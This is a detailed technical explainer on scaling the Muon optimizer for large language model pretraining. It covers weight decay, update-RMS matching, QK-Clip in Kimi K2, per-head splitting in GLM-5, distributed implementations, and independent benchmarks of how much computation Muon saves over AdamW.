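Muon set its first record by training a 124-million-parameter model in 25 minutes. Kimi K2 has more than 8,000 times as many parameters and trained for about 231,000 steps. Some problems that hardly matter in a short run on a small model become serious at this scale. Moonshot AI solved two of them while building Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model described in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025). A third became urgent only when the company trained a larger model before K2.

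### Weights that outgrew their number format

Jordan's original version of Muon had no weight decay. When Liu and colleagues trained larger models on more tokens, Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank. The weights and layer outputs kept growing until they exceeded the range where bfloat16 is precise, and the researchers suspected this hurt the model. The gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers widens as the numbers grow, from 1/128 between 1 and 2 to 1/2 between 64 and 128.

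Muon's steps do not shrink with the gradient, so steps that keep pushing in the same direction add up without limit unless weight decay counteracts them. If O is the orthogonalized momentum after any scaling and η is the learning rate, each step can raise the spectral norm of the weights W by at most η‖O‖, while decay with coefficient λ lowers it by ηλ‖W‖. Growth must therefore stop by the time ‖W‖ reaches ‖O‖/λ, which is ten times ‖O‖ at the value Moonshot used, λ = 0.1.

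Liu and colleagues tested weight decay by training an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, about five times the compute-optimal amount for that size. Muon without decay learned faster at first, but some of its weights grew too large. Muon with decay finished with a lower validation loss than both the original version and AdamW. A short competition run would not have revealed this advantage, which appeared only later in training.

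Moonshot also applied decay to the learned gains in the model's normalization layers, which rescale each activation vector to a standard size and then multiply every entry by a gain. AdamW trains these gains, but without decay they could still enlarge every layer's outputs. Liu and colleagues call this use of decay crucial for stability.

### Matching the size of AdamW's updates

Exact orthogonalization gives every update the same spectral norm, but the size of the entries depends on the shape of the matrix. Suppose an A×B update has r singular values equal to one and the rest equal to zero. Its squared entries add up to r, so their average is r/(AB). At full rank, r is the smaller of A and B, and the update RMS is

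1/√max(A, B).

A 2,048×2,048 matrix has an update RMS of 0.022, and a 2,048×8,192 matrix has half that, 0.011. A 512×128 block for a single attention head would have 0.044. Liu and colleagues measured values close to this formula during training. They argue that updates to the largest matrices are too small for the model to use its full capacity, while updates to small blocks are large enough to cause instability.

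Moonshot also wanted Muon to share one learning rate and one decay coefficient with AdamW, which still trains the remaining weights. In practice AdamW's update RMS, before the learning rate multiplies it, is usually between 0.2 and 0.4. Liu and colleagues therefore multiply Muon's orthogonalized momentum by

0.2 · √max(A, B),

which makes the update RMS 0.2 for any full-rank matrix. Muon can then reuse the learning rate and weight decay that someone has already tuned for AdamW.

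The value 0.2 came from a test on small models, which Liu and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens:

| Muon's update RMS | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 3.503 | 3.374 | 3.325 | 3.314 | 3.543 |

The losses at 0.2 and 0.4 are nearly equal, so the exact choice matters little within AdamW's usual range. The loss is higher both below and above that range.

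A second test concerned the correction for shape. Liu and colleagues changed the 800-million-parameter model so that its feed-forward matrices were four times as long as they were wide, which exaggerates the problem. They compared three ways of scaling the update after 4 billion tokens of a 20-billion-token schedule:

| Scaling, for hidden width H | Validation loss | RMS of query weights | RMS of feed-forward weights |
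|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 · √H for every matrix | 2.812 | 0.036 | 0.025 |
| Rescale each update to an RMS of exactly 0.2 | 2.789 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| 0.2 · √max(A, B) | 2.789 | 0.035 | 0.049 |

For a matrix of length 4H, the shape correction doubles the update, since √(4H) is twice √H. The feed-forward weights therefore grew about twice as large, and the loss fell by 0.023. Exact rescaling gave no further benefit and required measuring every update, so Moonshot chose the formula. The test stopped at a fifth of its schedule and used a deliberately extreme shape. It is good evidence that long matrices need larger updates, but weaker evidence for this formula. The formula gives updates entries of similar size across matrices, so it departs from the spectral condition as width grows.

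### Attention scores above 1,000

Moonlight trained on 5.7 trillion tokens without a spike in its loss. But early in the run, the highest attention score passed 100 in some layers, while scores stayed lower in a version trained with AdamW. Only about one score in 10,000 was above 100, and the maximum later fell without any intervention.

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies a token's activation vector x by one matrix to get a query, xW_q, and by another to get a key, xW_k. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one's query and the other's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to one, so a token whose score is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. When scores reach the hundreds, a single token usually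 receives almost all the weight, and hardly any gradient passes back through the softmax.

The warning became more serious with Moonshot's next test, described in *Kimi K2* (2025). The test used a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. The model had 53 billion parameters, with 9 billion active for any one token. Under Muon without the new safeguard, its highest score quickly passed 1,000. According to the paper, scores that large usually lead to large loss spikes and sometimes make training diverge.

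Existing remedies did not suit K2. Soft-capping limits each score after the head computes it, but the dot product itself can keep growing. QK-Norm rescales the queries and keys before the head multiplies them. But K2 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which saves memory by storing a short compressed vector for each token. QK-Norm can't be applied to MLA because the finished model never computes the full keys when it runs.

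The Kimi Team's solution, QK-Clip, acts on the weights instead. After each optimizer step, it checks the highest score S that each head produced in the batch. If S is above a threshold τ, it computes γ = τ/S and makes the changes

W_q ← √γ · W_q and W_k ← √γ · W_k.

Each score contains one factor from each matrix, so clipping multiplies it by γ. With τ = 100 and a highest score of 400, γ is 0.25, so clipping halves both matrices and the highest score falls to 100. The model computes S during the forward pass, and clipping does not change the current step's activations or gradients.

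The Kimi Team found that scores exploded in only a few heads, so QK-Clip scales only those heads, each by its own factor. A simpler version would scale all heads based on the largest score in the model. In MLA, all heads share the part of each key that encodes the token's position, so shrinking it for one head would affect the rest. QK-Clip leaves that part unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the head's query by γ instead of √γ.

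MuonClip is Muon with weight decay, update-RMS matching and QK-Clip. To check whether clipping does any harm, the Kimi Team trained two models, each with 3 billion parameters, 0.5 billion of them active, one with plain Muon and the other with MuonClip at an aggressive threshold of 30. The loss curves were almost identical, and scores on other tasks showed no statistically significant decline.

### The K2 run

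K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, but only 32 billion are active for each token, because each token uses 8 of the 384 experts in a layer. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens in batches of 67 million tokens. After a 500-step warm-up, the learning rate stayed at 0.0002 for the first 10 trillion tokens and then fell gradually to 0.00002. The decay coefficient was 0.1 throughout, and τ was 100.

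The highest score soon reached 100, and QK-Clip held it there. During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the attention heads (about 500 of 3,904) exceeded the threshold at least once. Scores then fell below 100 in every head, so QK-Clip had no effect for the remaining 70% or so of the run. The Kimi Team published the unsmoothed loss at each step after the very beginning, and the curve has no spikes.

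The run shows that MuonClip can train a model of this size stably. It is less certain that K2 needed QK-Clip, because Moonshot did not train a second K2 without it. Moonlight's scores rose above 100 and then fell without clipping, and the *Kimi K2* report presents the 53-billion-parameter model's scores as a danger sign, not as the cause of a failed run. But a score above 1,000 in a model one twentieth of K2's size was a good reason to take a precaution that required little compute.

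Moonshot also used Muon after pretraining, for fine-tuning on example answers and for reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues had earlier tested every combination of pretraining and fine-tuning optimizer on Moonlight. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model that used Muon in both stages scored 68.0%, while the other three combinations scored between 62.1% and 64.9%. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, another company's model, it scored 85.8% with Muon and 89.8% with Adam. A developer with AdamW-trained models therefore has little to gain from switching to Muon for fine-tuning alone.

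### Why scores grow faster under Muon

An attention score is at most the product of the lengths of the two activation vectors and the spectral norms of W_q and W_k, divided by the square root of the head dimension. Normalization layers keep the vectors' lengths bounded, so scores can explode only if the spectral norm of at least one of the matrices grows. If both norms double, the bound on the score quadruples.

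Weight decay does not prevent this because the limit it sets on the weights is too high. For a matrix whose longer side is 7,168, K2's hidden width, the scaled update has a spectral norm of about 17. With a decay coefficient of 0.1, the weights could reach a norm of about 170, and two such matrices could together stretch their inputs by a factor of almost 29,000.

The Kimi Team offer a hypothesis about why Muon enlarges these norms more than AdamW does. Muon's updates act about equally strongly in every direction, whereas a few large singular values dominate a typical Adam update. The weights' singular values are also more evenly spread under Muon than under AdamW, as was the case for more than 90% of the weight matrices in Moonlight. The Kimi Team argue that with so many strong directions in both the weights and the updates, an update is more likely to line up with an existing direction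 and enlarge its singular value.

The flatter spectra support this argument's premise but not its conclusion. At the same update RMS, a concentrated update has a larger spectral norm than a flat one. For a 4,096×4,096 matrix with an update RMS of 0.2, Muon's update has a spectral norm of 12.8, while a rank-one update has a norm of 819. If a concentrated update lined up with the weight matrix's singular vectors, it could enlarge a singular value far more in one step than Muon could. The hypothesis therefore requires Muon's updates to line up much more often or more persistently, and the Kimi Team did not measure whether they do.

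Experience with another large model, GLM-5, suggests that the grouping of attention heads also matters. A team at the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University had trained its predecessor, GLM-4.5, with a version of Muon that orthogonalized the query weights of all heads as one matrix, and likewise the key and value weights. For GLM-5, the team split each of these matrices by head and orthogonalized the pieces separately, a method it calls Muon Split (*GLM-5*, 2026). Attention scores then remained stable throughout pretraining without any clipping.

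Each head's update still has equal singular values, so flat updates alone probably do not cause scores to explode. The GLM-5 team attributes the benefit to letting the weights of different heads change at different scales. Splitting also limits how far a single head can move in one step. Suppose there are 64 heads, each with 2,048 inputs and 128 outputs. Under Moonshot's scaling rule, the update to the combined 8,192×2,048 matrix has a spectral norm of 18.1, and in the extreme case one head's share can have the same norm. If Muon treats the head as a separate 128×2,048 matrix, the limit is 9.05. This would fit Moonshot's observation that only a few heads have exploding scores, although GLM-5 differs from K2 in too many ways for a direct comparison.

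The GLM-5 team introduced Muon Split to improve the model's quality. In tests with Muon, MLA had performed worse than grouped-query attention, an alternative that stores more data per token. Splitting recovered most of the difference on two of these three tests:

| Test | Grouped-query attention | MLA | MLA with Muon Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 53.3 | 48.9 | 51.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 38.5 | 33.5 | 36.7 |
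| GSM8K (mathematics) | 47.6 | 46.2 | 45.0 |

Smaller experiments are less favourable to full splitting. *When and Why Grouping Attention Heads Accelerates Muon Optimization* (2026) compares the two methods on GPT-2 Small. The loss fell faster at first with separate heads, but orthogonalizing the full matrix gave a lower loss later. A recent record-setting NanoGPT speedrun used an intermediate grouping, orthogonalizing the query and key weights two heads at a time. The search for the best grouping began with Vlado Boza's early advice to separate the query, key and value matrices, and it is still going on.

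### Orthogonalizing a matrix across many GPUs

Large training runs spread a model's weights, gradients and optimizer data over many GPUs. This is easy with AdamW because it updates each weight separately, so a GPU can process its slice of a matrix without the rest. Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration needs the whole momentum matrix, because every entry of the result can depend on every entry of the momentum.

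In Moonshot's Distributed Muon, each GPU stores only a slice of the momentum. At every step, the GPUs that share a matrix exchange their slices. Each GPU then assembles the full matrix, orthogonalizes it and keeps only its own slice of the result.

The extra exchange increases communication by at most a quarter. For each weight, distributed AdamW sends a 4-byte gradient and a 4-byte updated weight. Distributed Muon also sends 2 bytes of momentum in bfloat16, for a total of 10 bytes instead of 8. Liu and colleagues expect the ratio of Muon's communication to AdamW's to be closer to 1 than to 1.25 in practice. They say the optimizer usually takes 1–3% as long as the forward and backward passes.

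Ahn, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dion*, object that every GPU in the group repeats the same matrix multiplications. They estimate that this design would add more than 278 days of optimizer computation to a run on the scale of Llama 3 405B. Jordan's limit of 0.5% added time for a model of that size assumed that the cluster does the work for each matrix only once. If 1,000 GPUs all repeat that work instead of sharing it, the added time can rise from 0.5% of the run to five times its length. The low overhead Moonshot reported does not refute the objection, because Moonlight is much smaller than Llama 3 405B and has smaller matrices.

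Ahn and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, propose an optimizer called Dion, which never assembles a full matrix on one GPU. It updates only r directions at a time, where r can be much smaller than the width. For a weight matrix with fan-out m and fan-in n, each step works as follows:

1. Add the new gradient to the momentum to get B = M + G.
2. Multiply B by Q, an n×r matrix saved from the previous step, and orthogonalize the columns of the result to get P.
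3. Compute R = BᵀP, so that PRᵀ approximates B using r directions.
4. Scale each column of R to length one to get the new Q.
5. Change the weights by −η√(m/n) · PQᵀ.
6. Set the new momentum to B − (1 − μ)PRᵀ, where μ is the momentum coefficient.

Step 6 shrinks only the part of the momentum that the approximation captured. The part it missed is not reduced and can enter a later update. When r is small, P and Q are much narrower than the weight matrix. The GPUs can orthogonalize P while each holds only some of its rows. Even with r equal to the full width, Dion needs about 14.5mn² + 2.2n³ operations, compared with 20mn² + 10n³ for five Newton–Schulz steps, where n is the shorter side.

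Ahn and colleagues tested Dion on models with 120 million to 3 billion parameters. A low rank hurt the larger models less, which is encouraging, but all the models tested were far smaller than those for which the distribution problem is most serious.

NVIDIA's software can keep full orthogonalization and avoid most of the repetition by assigning whole layers to GPUs instead of equal slices of every layer. Each GPU orthogonalizes the matrices in its layers and sends the updated weights to the others. Because layers differ in size, some GPUs have more work than others, and those that finish first must wait.

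Some large runs also split single matrices among GPUs during the forward and backward passes. NVIDIA's software has three modes for this case. In duplicated mode, the GPUs exchange their pieces once and each does the full calculation. In distributed mode, they share the multiplications but must communicate during every Newton–Schulz step. In blockwise mode, each GPU orthogonalizes only its own piece, which requires no communication but produces a different update from orthogonalizing the whole matrix, much as Muon Split does.

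In 2026 NVIDIA measured the training speed of two models with this software, in trillions of operations per second per GPU:

| Model | GPUs | AdamW | Muon, total | Muon, model only | Newton–Schulz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 256 | 1,051 | 1,080 | 1,029 | 51 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 8 | 713 | 721 | 686 | 35 |

The work on the model itself was about 2% slower with Muon than with AdamW for K2, and about 4% slower for Qwen3. Muon's total for K2 is higher than AdamW's because it includes the Newton–Schulz arithmetic. To train K2 to the same loss as quickly as AdamW, Muon would have to take at least 2% fewer steps.

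The amount of extra arithmetic also depends on the batch size. According to NVIDIA's figures, Newton–Schulz takes about 5% as much arithmetic as the model itself. In K2's training, each expert processed on average 1/48 of a 67-million-token batch, and its matrices had a short side of 2,048. By the earlier formula, the extra arithmetic for the experts was therefore at most 5 · 2,048 · 48/67,000,000, or about 0.7%. NVIDIA's test probably used smaller batches. NVIDIA was measuring its own software, but it has published the settings so that others can repeat the measurements.

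### Confirmed users

DeepSeek trained earlier models with AdamW but adopted Muon for DeepSeek-V4, whose model card cites faster convergence and greater stability. Moonshot, which invented QK-Clip, also still uses Muon. Its latest model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), and was released on 16 July 2026 according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, lists K3's optimizer as Per-Head Muon, which treats attention heads independently, and cites Moonshot's technical blog.

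| Developer | Model | Size and use of Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Moonlight (2025) | 16 billion parameters, 3 billion active; weight decay and update-RMS matching |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion active; MuonClip |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion parameters; Per-Head Muon, according to SemiAnalysis |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4.5 (2025) | 355 billion parameters, 32 billion active; Muon without splitting by head |
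| Zhipu AI | GLM-5 (2026) | 744 billion parameters, 40 billion active, 28.5 trillion tokens; Muon Split |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Muon with ten Newton–Schulz steps |

Smaller projects have adopted Muon too. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which presents a family of Portuguese language models, compares AdamW alone with a combination of Muon and AdamW on about 25 billion tokens. With the combination, the size of the gradient fluctuated less from step to step (0.077 against 0.191 on the paper's measure), and the developers used it for the full run. Researchers are still comparing Muon with related optimizers. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tests it against SOAP, which combines Shampoo with Adam, on models with up to 72 billion parameters.

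Companies risk a lot of money when they choose an optimizer for their largest models, so three competitors' decisions to use Muon are good evidence that it works at this scale. They are weaker evidence that Muon saves computation, because the companies also changed their data and architectures. Moonshot compared Muon directly with AdamW and estimated that Muon needed about half the computation, but the models in that comparison were much smaller than K2.

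Closed laboratories seldom disclose their optimizers, and OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's. Companies that publish a model's weights may not name its optimizer either, and Liu and colleagues list the optimizers for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 2 as unknown. NVIDIA's test with Qwen3 does not mean that Alibaba trained the model with Muon. All the large models in the table come from Chinese companies that describe their training publicly, so the table may reflect who publishes such details more than who uses Muon.

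## How much computation does Muon save?

Moonshot AI estimated in 2025 that Muon needs about 52% as much computation as AdamW to reach the same loss. Two independent benchmarks from September 2025 were less favourable. In one, Muon saved at most 29% of the training tokens, and only about 9% with the largest model. In the other, two optimizers closely related to AdamW beat Muon.

Papers usually report these results as a speed-up, which is the amount of data or computation AdamW needs divided by the amount the other optimizer needs. A speed-up of 2× saves 50%, 1.4× saves 29%, and 1.1× saves 9%. Moonshot estimates a speed-up of 1.9×.

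### Moonshot's scaling experiment

Liu and colleagues trained dense models, in which every token uses every parameter, at five sizes with each optimizer. The models ranged from 399 million parameters trained on 8.9 billion tokens to 1.5 billion parameters trained on 38.9 billion tokens. These runs used 22 to 26 tokens per parameter, close to the compute-optimal ratio, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. DeepMind's 2022 study of its Chinchilla model put that ratio at about 20.

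Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND operations. To tune AdamW, Liu and colleagues fixed C and looked for the best combination of N and D. They then searched over learning rates and batch sizes, and repeated the procedure two or three times. For Muon they reused AdamW's best settings, which update-RMS matching makes possible. This favoured AdamW, because they didn't look for the settings that suit Muon best. But the search they describe left out AdamW's weight decay and warm-up, which can also affect the final loss.

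They fitted a curve to each optimizer's losses:

Muon: loss = 2.506 · C^(−0.052)

AdamW: loss = 2.608 · C^(−0.054)

The paper does not state the unit of C, but it is almost certainly the petaflop/s-day, a common unit in such fits. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the five models each took between 0.25 and 4 petaflop/s-days to train. With this unit, the curves give realistic losses between 2.3 and 2.8.

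Because the exponents are small, a slight difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in computation. At 4 units, the curves give a loss of 2.42 for AdamW and 2.33 for Muon. Muon's loss is less than 4% lower, but AdamW needs about twice the computation to reach it. An error of 1% in AdamW's loss changes the estimate of its computation by about 20%, so the estimate depends heavily on the quality of the tuning.

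### What the curves imply for larger models

Setting the two losses equal gives the computation Muon needs to match an AdamW run:

C(Muon) / C(AdamW) = 0.464 · C(AdamW)^0.038.

The factor 0.464 is (2.506/2.608)^(1/0.052), and the exponent is 0.054/0.052 − 1. AdamW's loss falls slightly faster as computation grows, so Muon's advantage shrinks:

| AdamW run that Muon must match | Petaflop/s-days | Muon's share of that computation |
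|---|---|---|
| Smallest model in Moonshot's experiment | 0.25 | 44% |
| Largest model in Moonshot's experiment | 4 | 49% |
| 3 billion active parameters, 3 trillion tokens | 625 | 59% |
| Kimi K2's size, 32 billion active parameters, 15.5 trillion tokens | 34,000 | 69% |

Within the experiment's range, the published curves give a slightly larger saving than the 48% Liu and colleagues report. At K2's scale, the saving would be 31%, a speed-up of about 1.4×.

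This last figure is very uncertain. K2 took about 8,500 times as much computation as the largest model in the experiment, and it is a mixture-of-experts model, whereas the curves describe dense ones. Rounding in the published exponents alone could put Muon's share at K2's scale anywhere from 57% to 85%. The curves also lack a constant term for the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, which matters more as models improve. Still, AdamW's exponent is larger than Muon's however they are rounded, so Moonshot's data suggest that the saving shrinks with scale.

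### The same model trained with both optimizers

Liu and colleagues also trained a version of Moonlight with AdamW, keeping the architecture and training settings the same. They compared the two versions after 1.2 trillion tokens:

| Test | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 57.4 | 58.1 |
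| BBH (reasoning) | 45.3 | 43.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.3 | 37.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 49.2 | 52.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 43.8 | 45.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.1 | 19.8 |

Muon also scored higher on three Chinese-language tests, so it won ten of eleven comparisons. Its largest gains were in programming and mathematics. The two optimizers scored about the same on MMLU, and AdamW scored higher on BBH. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so Muon's lead of 7.9 points there means just 13 more correct solutions. Each optimizer was run only once, so it is hard to tell how much of any single difference is due to chance.

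The comparison was also made early, when Moonlight had completed only about a fifth of its training and its learning rate was still at about 89% of its peak. Loss usually falls considerably as the learning rate decays, and some optimizers may benefit from this more than others. The match therefore shows that Muon was ahead at that point, but doesn't establish how large its lead would have been at the end of training.

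Moonshot compared the finished Moonlight only with other companies' models, and differences in training data can affect such comparisons more than the optimizer does. For example, a DeepSeek model with the same architecture, trained with AdamW on 1.33 trillion tokens, scored 53.3 on MMLU and 31.4 on GSM8K. Moonshot's AdamW version scored 6.9 points higher on MMLU and 12.4 points higher on GSM8K, with fewer training tokens. Switching to Muon added only another 0.2 and 1.2 points, respectively.

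### Smaller gains against a better-tuned AdamW

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained on one to eight times the compute-optimal number of tokens and measured the loss only at the end of each run.

The Stanford team tuned far more settings than Moonshot did. For AdamW, they tuned the learning rate, weight decay, warm-up, batch size, gradient clipping and the constants of the running averages. For each of six combinations of model size and data, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. They did the same for the other optimizers. For larger models, they searched only the settings whose best values shift with scale.

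To measure the speed-up at a given model size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss after D tokens,

loss = α · D^(−B) + β,

and used it to find how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's result. For example, if Muon reached a certain loss after 10 billion tokens and the curve put AdamW there after 13 billion, the speed-up would be 1.3×.

The optimizers that work on whole matrices, including Muon and SOAP, were the fastest. Their speed-up peaked at 1.4× for the 130-million-parameter model, then fell to about 1.3× at 300 and 520 million parameters and about 1.1× at 1.2 billion. At that largest size, a version of AdamW with Nesterov momentum did about as well without orthogonalization. Muon's lower loss did not lead to better scores on a set of standard tests, where the largest models averaged 66.98% with Muon and 67.15% with AdamW.

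The team then fitted scaling curves to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would have a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and the compute-optimal number of tokens. This is another long extrapolation, since such a run would take about 34 times as much computation as a compute-optimal run at 1.2 billion parameters.

The amount of data also affected the ranking. Muon was the best optimizer at one to four times the compute-optimal number of tokens, but SOAP and a related method, Kron, overtook it at eight times. With the 300-million-parameter model, SOAP was still ahead of Muon at sixteen times. Developers often train far beyond the compute-optimal point because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. It is unclear whether K2 was trained past the point where SOAP and Kron overtake Muon, because it used about 15 tokens per parameter but more than 480 per active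 parameter.

### How tuning changes the answer

Many papers that proposed optimizers tested them on models of about 100 million parameters against AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0006, taken from GPT-3's training recipe. Wen and colleagues found that raising the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. If a new optimizer is 1.3 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW, but the AdamW baseline needs twice as many tokens as a well-tuned one, the measured speed-up will be 2.6×. Much of the 2× advantage that several papers claimed could have come from the baseline's low learning rate.

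Settings other than the learning rate also matter. In one search on a small model, Wen and colleagues started with what proved to be the best AdamW learning rate, 0.008. Lengthening the warm-up and halving the batch size still lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. On Moonshot's AdamW curve, the same proportional drop corresponds to about 20% of the computation.

Using the same settings for every optimizer isn't fair either. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer that moves each weight by the sign of its momentum. Comparing the two at 0.1 would have put Lion at a disadvantage.

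The length of the test matters too, because early leads often shrink. In Moonshot's test of update sizes, AdamW's loss after 2,000 steps was 3.679 and Muon's was 3.325, a gap of more than 10%. The gap is about 4% on Moonshot's scaling curves, which were fitted to full runs of other models. Wen and colleagues found that loss curves can cross several times as the learning rate decays, and they cite Moonshot's paper as an example of judging optimizers at intermediate checkpoints. This objection applies to the comparison at 1.2 trillion tokens, but not to the scaling experiment if its models completed their schedules, as the compute-optimal design implies.

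Moonshot's team also searched for AdamW's learning rate and batch size rather than relying on the old GPT-3 settings. But it used a much lower learning rate than Wen and colleagues found to be best. Moonshot used about 0.0009 for a model with 545 million parameters, while Wen and colleagues generally found the best rates between 0.004 and 0.008 at 520 million. Moonshot's model was wider, with 1,792 units per layer against 1,024, but by the muP rule this explains only a factor of 1.75, which leaves most of the gap. Other differences in architecture or data could explain the rest, or Moonshot's learning rate for AdamW may have been too low, in which case the 48% saving is an overestimate.

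At 1.2 billion parameters, the Stanford team predicted the best settings from smaller models instead of searching for them. A full search for AdamW improved the loss by no more than 0.003 over the predicted settings, but the team reports no such check for Muon. If the predicted learning rate was slightly wrong for Muon, part of the decline to 1.1× comes from the tuning. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) supports this possibility, since it finds a steady speed-up of about 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the settings follow suitable scaling rules.

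For dense models of about a billion parameters, 1.1× to 1.4× is therefore a better estimate of Muon's speed-up over well-tuned AdamW than 1.9×. Moonshot's 1.9× could still be right for its own data and architecture, but no independent benchmark here has reproduced it.

### A benchmark that Muon did not win

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) ranked the optimizers differently in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. The EPFL team trained about 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters, using roughly 30,000 GPU-hours. They tested both Jordan's original Muon and Moonshot's version with weight decay, which they call D-Muon.

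At 720 million parameters, two variants of AdamW, AdEMAMix and MARS, had the lowest losses by a clear margin. AdEMAMix adds a second, much slower running average of the gradient. MARS reduces noise by correcting each gradient using its change since the previous step. D-Muon performed consistently at every model size, while the original Muon got worse relative to the others as models grew. This independently confirms Moonshot's finding that Muon needs weight decay.

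The ranking of optimizers again depended on the length of training. With 124-million-parameter models and small batches, D-Muon was the best after 1 billion tokens. In longer runs, AdEMAMix was the best and AdamW closed the gap with D-Muon.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the two benchmarks disagree about MARS and Muon mainly because of batch size. The EPFL team's most carefully tuned experiments used batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, whereas the Stanford batches had at least 400,000. Gradients from small batches are noisy, which favours methods that average the noise away. Noise is a less likely explanation for the EPFL experiments at 720 million parameters, which used batches of 1 million tokens. For those, Wen and colleagues point to the learning rates. The EPFL team had carried over rates of 0.001 to 0.002 from smaller models, and these are lower than the best rates at Stanford.

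The learning-rate schedule may also have slightly worsened Muon's results. Semenov and colleagues usually lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, but the original Muon did better with a schedule that keeps the rate constant for most of training and lowers it at the end. They found that the two schedules generally differ by less than 5% of the computation. A 5% difference would be about half of the saving from a 1.1× speed-up.

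### Larger batches

The strongest argument for Muon in large training runs concerns batch size. Companies prefer large batches because they can divide each one among more GPUs and finish training in fewer steps. Averaging over more examples makes the gradient less noisy, so each step makes more progress. Beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, the gradient is already accurate and most extra tokens add little.

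In an approximation that researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018, a run with batch size B needs

E · (1 + B/B*) tokens,

where B* is the critical batch size and E is the number of tokens needed with very small batches. Suppose two optimizers have the same E, but B* is 10 million tokens for AdamW and 40 million for Muon. With batches of 1 million tokens, AdamW needs 1.1E and Muon 1.025E, a saving of 7%. With batches of 50 million tokens, AdamW needs 6E and Muon 2.25E, a saving of more than 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same pair of optimizers could give a small speed-up in an academic benchmark and a large one on a company's cluster.

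Experiments at Essential AI support this explanation. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining*, which studies models with up to 4 billion parameters, finds that Muon keeps its data efficiency better than AdamW when the batch size is far above its critical value. As a result, Muon offers a better trade-off between computation and training time.

In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), NVIDIA researchers tested much larger models. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 3 trillion tokens, using batches of 25 million tokens for AdamW and 25, 50 and 75 million for Muon. They also trained a model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, on 1 trillion tokens, with batches of 25 million for AdamW and 50 million for Muon. They raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, which keeps the random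 part of each update about the same size.

On the 30-billion-parameter model, Muon had a lower training loss and fewer loss spikes than AdamW at equal batch size. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW even with twice the batch size. The 30-billion-parameter run took about nine times as much computation as the 7-billion-parameter run for which Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would fall behind. It does not test that prediction directly, because the architecture and the amount of data differ, but it shows that Muon's advantage can persist at larger scales.

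The average scores on tests were closer:

| Model and test | AdamW, 25 million | Muon, 25 million | Muon, 50 million | Muon, 75 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion, MMLU | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| 30 billion, programming | 62.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 61.9 |
| 30 billion, mathematics | 79.7 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 |
| 72 billion, MMLU | 74.6 | – | 74.9 | – |
| 72 billion, programming | 59.0 | – | 63.5 | – |
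| 72 billion, mathematics | 84.0 | – | 80.8 | – |

Tripling Muon's batch size did little harm to the 30-billion-parameter model. But Moonshot's large gains in programming and mathematics did not recur consistently. At equal batch size, both optimizers had the same programming average, and on the larger model Muon scored 4.5 points higher in programming but 3.2 points lower in mathematics.

AdamW did not benefit as Muon did when NVIDIA's researchers gave it batches of 50 million tokens. They used the same square-root rule and the same gradual increase in batch size at the start of training, but did not adjust the constants of AdamW's running averages to the larger batch. This could matter because larger batches mean fewer steps, and Semenov and colleagues found that they had to retune such constants when the number of steps fell. The gradual increase also complicates the 72-billion-parameter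 comparison, because Muon's run had it and AdamW's smaller-batch run did not.

A modified version of SOAP was also stable with batches of up to about 100 million tokens, and had a slightly lower loss than Muon for most of the run. NVIDIA's researchers recommend it over Muon when there is enough memory for the several additional matrices that SOAP stores for each layer.

### Tokens, arithmetic and time

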